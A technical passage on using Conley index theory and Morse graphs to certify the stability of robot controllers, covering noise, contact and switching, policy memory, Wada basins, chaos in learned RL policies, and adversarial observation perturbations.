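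The node's size is often more useful. If the largest angle and speed in its cells are acceptable, it doesn't matter whether the pole wobbles. If they are too large, the engineer can subdivide the cells until the node is small enough or the wobble and the equilibrium fall into separate nodes.

### Noise without a limit

A state that starts in an attracting block stays there under changing disturbances as long as they always remain below the block's margin. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so at every step it has some chance of pushing the state out. Over a compact block this chance has a positive minimum, so the state eventually leaves with probability 1.

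For f_1.5, the block [1.25, 2] gives an exact answer because the map sends every state in it to 1.5. The state leaves if the noise is below −0.25 or above 0.5. With one step per second, the average time before it leaves depends strongly on the noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of leaving per step | Average time in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 days |
| 0.0625 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 hours |
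| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3 minutes |

The margin still gives a guarantee for a limited time. If the noise exceeds the margin with probability at most p at each step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, the chance of leaving within n steps is at most np. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, the bound is 1.7% over an eight-hour day.

This bound gets worse as variables are added. If each of a humanoid's 67 variables has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined noise typically has a length of about 0.41, which exceeds a margin of 0.25 at almost every step, even if most of the noise is in harmless directions. The engineer would need a separate margin for each direction.

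Most theoretical work on escape assumed unbounded noise, according to *Escape from attracting sets in randomly perturbed systems* (2010). The paper shows that escape under bounded noise requires a minimum noise amplitude, and it calculates how the escape rate grows just above that threshold. For the upper attractor of f_1.5, the threshold is 0.25. With noise of up to 0.26, a trajectory at 1.5 needs at least five pushes in a row to get past the fixed point at 1, and the first few must be almost at full strength. A trajectory may therefore stay in a block for a very long time even if the block's margin is slightly too small.

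Mathematicians have also extended Morse decompositions to noisy systems. *The random case of Conley's theorem* defines random Morse sets and proves that no cycles exist between them. *Attractor-repeller pair, Morse decomposition and Lyapunov function for random dynamical systems* adds a Lyapunov function that depends on both the state and the noise. These results describe the dynamics for each possible history of the noise, so an engineer who can't predict the noise can't mark the sets on a grid in advance, and still needs probabilities or escape times.

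### Contact and switching

*Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems* handles systems with sudden resets, such as robots that make and break contact, by replacing each reset with a short artificial motion. The guard is the set of states where a reset happens, such as those where a foot touches the ground, and the reset map gives the next state. If all trajectories near the guard reach it in a time that varies continuously with the starting state, the isolated invariant sets match those of the artificial system, so a non-trivial index still shows that an invariant set is not empty. Many models of walking and impacts meet this condition.

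The paper's rimless wheel rolls down a slope on its spokes. The paper's energy calculation implies that if a step begins at an angular speed between 0.3 and 0.7, in the model's units, the next begins between 0.44 and 0.62. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 is therefore an attracting block for the map from one step to the next, and the wheel keeps walking.

The paper's robustness theorem allows small changes in the motion between contacts, but not in the guard or the reset map. Even a small change in the reset map can alter the shape of the artificial state space, so the theorem does not cover a floor softer than the model assumes. For the wheel, a direct calculation shows how much the impact can vary. The model assumes that the wheel keeps about 70% of its angular speed at each impact, but the block remains valid for any value between 48% and 78%, even if it varies from step to step.

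*Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* computed the wheel's Morse graph on grids with 128 and 2,048 cells per axis, which gave 20 and 17 nodes respectively. Both graphs included the walking cycle and a saddle above it, each with the expected index, but the nodes with trivial indices changed with the resolution. The arrows came from sampled trajectories, so this agreement is encouraging but not a proof.

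The artificial motion also changes what an index means. A ball at rest on the floor has index 1 + t, the same as an attracting cycle, because it resets repeatedly in the artificial system. A working thermostat has the same index, but its temperature actually cycles. The paper identifies the thermostat's cycle as involving real motion because its resets never land in the guard.

A faulty thermostat shows what happens when the condition on the guard fails. It switches the heater on only at exactly 70 degrees and off only at exactly 80. In the exact model, a room that starts between these temperatures cycles forever. But a tiny disturbance when it should switch can make the thermostat miss the threshold, and the room then settles at 60 or 90 degrees.

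A policy that switches between controllers can have a similar problem. The hybrid acrobot controller switches near the goal, so a trajectory that grazes the edge of the switching region may or may not trigger the switch. For the region of attraction, the arrows only need to cover both outcomes. The paper leaves open how far algorithms can handle discontinuous systems in general.

### Memory, changing goals and partial observation

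If a policy has memory, the same pole angle and speed can produce different torques, so the robot's state alone no longer determines its next state. The closed-loop map must also include the memory. For Jongeneel and Moulay's pair of controllers, the memory is just which controller is active, so including it only doubles the number of cells.

A neural controller's memory can add thousands of variables to the system. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) trains policies with Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. The model's recurrent state has 4,096 numbers, so a cart and pole with four variables becomes a system with at least 4,100. One alternative to tracking the memory is to bound the torque over all its possible contents and draw arrows for every torque in that range. This is sound, but the range may be as wide as the motor allows.

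Partial observation does not always require a larger state. If a policy reacts only to the current image, and the state determines that image, the state still determines the torque. The state must be larger if the policy also uses earlier images. An analyst who has only images also needs several frames at a time, as Aladin and colleagues did.

When a changing goal is an extra state variable, nothing corrects a small error in it. Any error allowance then lets the goal drift from cell to cell, and the graph merges the outcomes for different goals. Treating the goal as an unknown parameter and computing one graph for each small range of goals is better.

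If a user can change the goal at any time, the graph needs arrows for every goal the user can choose. Suppose a robot on a line halves its distance to the current goal at each step, and the user can switch the goal between 0 and 1. The interval [−0.5, 1.5] is an attracting block for both goals, with a margin of 0.25. The robot therefore stays in the interval however often the user switches, although it may never settle.

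### Basins with intricate boundaries

Some basins are so intertwined that every point on their boundary has states from at least three basins arbitrarily close to it. *Ascertaining when a basin is Wada* (2018) calls these Wada basins. One example is a pendulum whose motor follows a fixed schedule:

ẍ + 0.2ẋ + sin x = 1.66 cos t

Here x is the angle from the hanging position. Recording the state once per period of the motor gives a map with three attractors. *How to detect Wada Basins* (2020) finds that their basins are Wada at this amplitude, but only partly Wada at 1.71, where there are four basins. In a map from *Basins of Attraction* (2025), a periodic push of at most 0.0015 helps produce a Wada boundary.

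A Morse graph can isolate the attractors and certify cells well inside each basin, but if the basin boundary is fractal, using smaller cells shrinks the undecided area near it only slowly. In a two-dimensional state space, that area is roughly proportional to w²⁻ᴰ, where w is the cell width and D is the boundary's fractal dimension. For a smooth curve, D is 1 and halving the width halves the area. If D were 1.8, halving the area would require cells 32 times narrower, and about a thousand times as many of them.

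Merging outcomes does not simplify the boundary between Wada basins. When a controller has one kind of success and two kinds of failure, treating both failures as one outcome usually removes the boundary between them. *Ascertaining when a basin is Wada* shows that merging Wada basins leaves the boundary unchanged unless all of them are merged. A cell with a boundary point in its interior contains some starting states that succeed and some that fail in each way.

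When a grid cell has paths to more than one attractor, the graph can guarantee only that a trajectory starting there reaches one of them or stays in a higher node forever. Any more specific claim has to be statistical. *From Basins to safe sets* (2026) describes machine learning methods that speed up estimates of how unpredictable a system's basins are. These estimates could show in advance how much a finer grid would help.

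### Chaos under learned policies

Young and Pugeault tested policies trained with soft actor-critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs for each combination. They displaced starting states by 10⁻⁴ and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent λ over 1,000 steps. A small gap between two trajectories grows by an average factor of about e^λ per step. They classed a system as chaotic if both λ was positive and volumes in the state space shrank overall.

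With no control inputs, the exponent λ was 0. Soft actor-critic and TD3 gave negative exponents on the three simplest tasks and positive ones on the four tasks with walking or running robots. In one walking example, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the trajectories separate after about 50 steps, and the total rewards varied significantly.

Dreamer V3 gave positive exponents on all seven tasks. Young and Pugeault then retrained it with a penalty on the spread between its predicted futures:

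| Task | Variables | Reward, out of 1,000 | λ | λ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 4 | 870 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart and pole, balance | 4 | 979 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart and pole, swing-up | 4 | 781 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 18 | 973 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 18 | 949 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 18 | 646 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 18 | 738 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

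The first two numerical columns after the number of variables are for the original policies. The penalty lowered λ on six tasks but made it negative on only one. When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, the penalty improved performance on four of the six tasks they tested.

The standing robot has the largest exponent and one of the highest rewards. At λ = 0.169, an error grows 10,000-fold in about 55 steps, so the robot's exact posture soon becomes unpredictable, yet it keeps standing. An attracting block that contained only standing postures would guarantee that the robot never falls, and the lowest reward inside the block would bound its reward at every step. Young and Pugeault's claim that worst-case performance is impossible to guarantee in a chaotic system is therefore too strong. Such a block is hard to find, however, because with 18 variables even two cells per axis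 give 262,144 cells, which are far too coarse to separate standing from falling.

A positive exponent is also not proof of chaos. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, note that an unstable equilibrium is enough to produce one. They study the discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. If λ exceeds −ln γ, small differences grow faster than their weights shrink. The returns from two starts a distance d apart are then guaranteed to differ by at most a constant times d^α, where

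α = −ln γ / λ

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.169, α is about 0.06. Halving this bound would require starting points more than 100,000 times closer together. Wang and colleagues add that if the dynamics are differentiable, the return over a finite number of steps is smooth. The "fractal" returns that Young and Pugeault report over 1,000 steps may therefore be smooth but extremely steep.

The return can be this sensitive even when the dynamics are simple. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a policy multiplies the state by a constant at each step and clips the result to [−1, 1], and the cost at each step is the distance from 0. If the constant is 4 and γ is 0.99, starting at 0 gives a total discounted cost of 0, while starting at 10⁻⁶ gives about 91. The Morse decomposition has only a repelling point at 0 and attractors at −1 and 1.

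### Large errors in small places

The theorem of Gameiro and colleagues requires the largest model error over all states to stay within a limit. A small average error is not enough, because a camera-based policy can be accurate almost everywhere and still fail badly in unfamiliar lighting or in a posture absent from its training data.

The location of an error can matter more than the number of states it affects. Suppose the true map equals arctan(4x) except between 1.392 and 1.394, where a misread image sends the robot to −2. This window covers only 0.2% of the block [1, 2], but it contains the attractor. Every trajectory that starts in the block enters the window within four steps and then ends up at the wrong attractor. If the window were between 1.9 and 1.902 instead, only trajectories that started inside it would fail.

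An engineer who knows which states are unfamiliar can treat them like obstacles by adding an arrow to the failure node from each cell that contains one. The certificate then covers only starting states from which the robot never visits the unfamiliar ones.

Adversarial inputs are harder to exclude because an attacker can change what the policy observes in any state. Huang and colleagues, cited by Young and Pugeault, degraded trained policies by adding a little carefully chosen noise to every observation. Kos and Song found that occasional attacks can be enough to degrade a policy. A small change in an observation can cause a large change in torque, which is a problem for an attracting block even though the attacker's choice of timing by itself is not.

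If the attacker can change observations only by a limited amount, a network verifier can bound the resulting torques, and the engineer can add arrows to cover the motions those torques could cause. If the attack is brief but has no such limit, the engineer can assume the worst torque and check whether the robot is still in the region of attraction when the attack ends.

If an attacker applies full torque in one direction to the physical pendulum of Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard for longer than ln 2/√(G/ℓ), or about 0.13 seconds, the motor can no longer catch the pole before it falls. This limit comes from a simplified calculation that linearises the equation of motion, ignores friction and starts with the pole upright and at rest. A stronger motor would not extend the limit, because the attacker would control the extra torque too.
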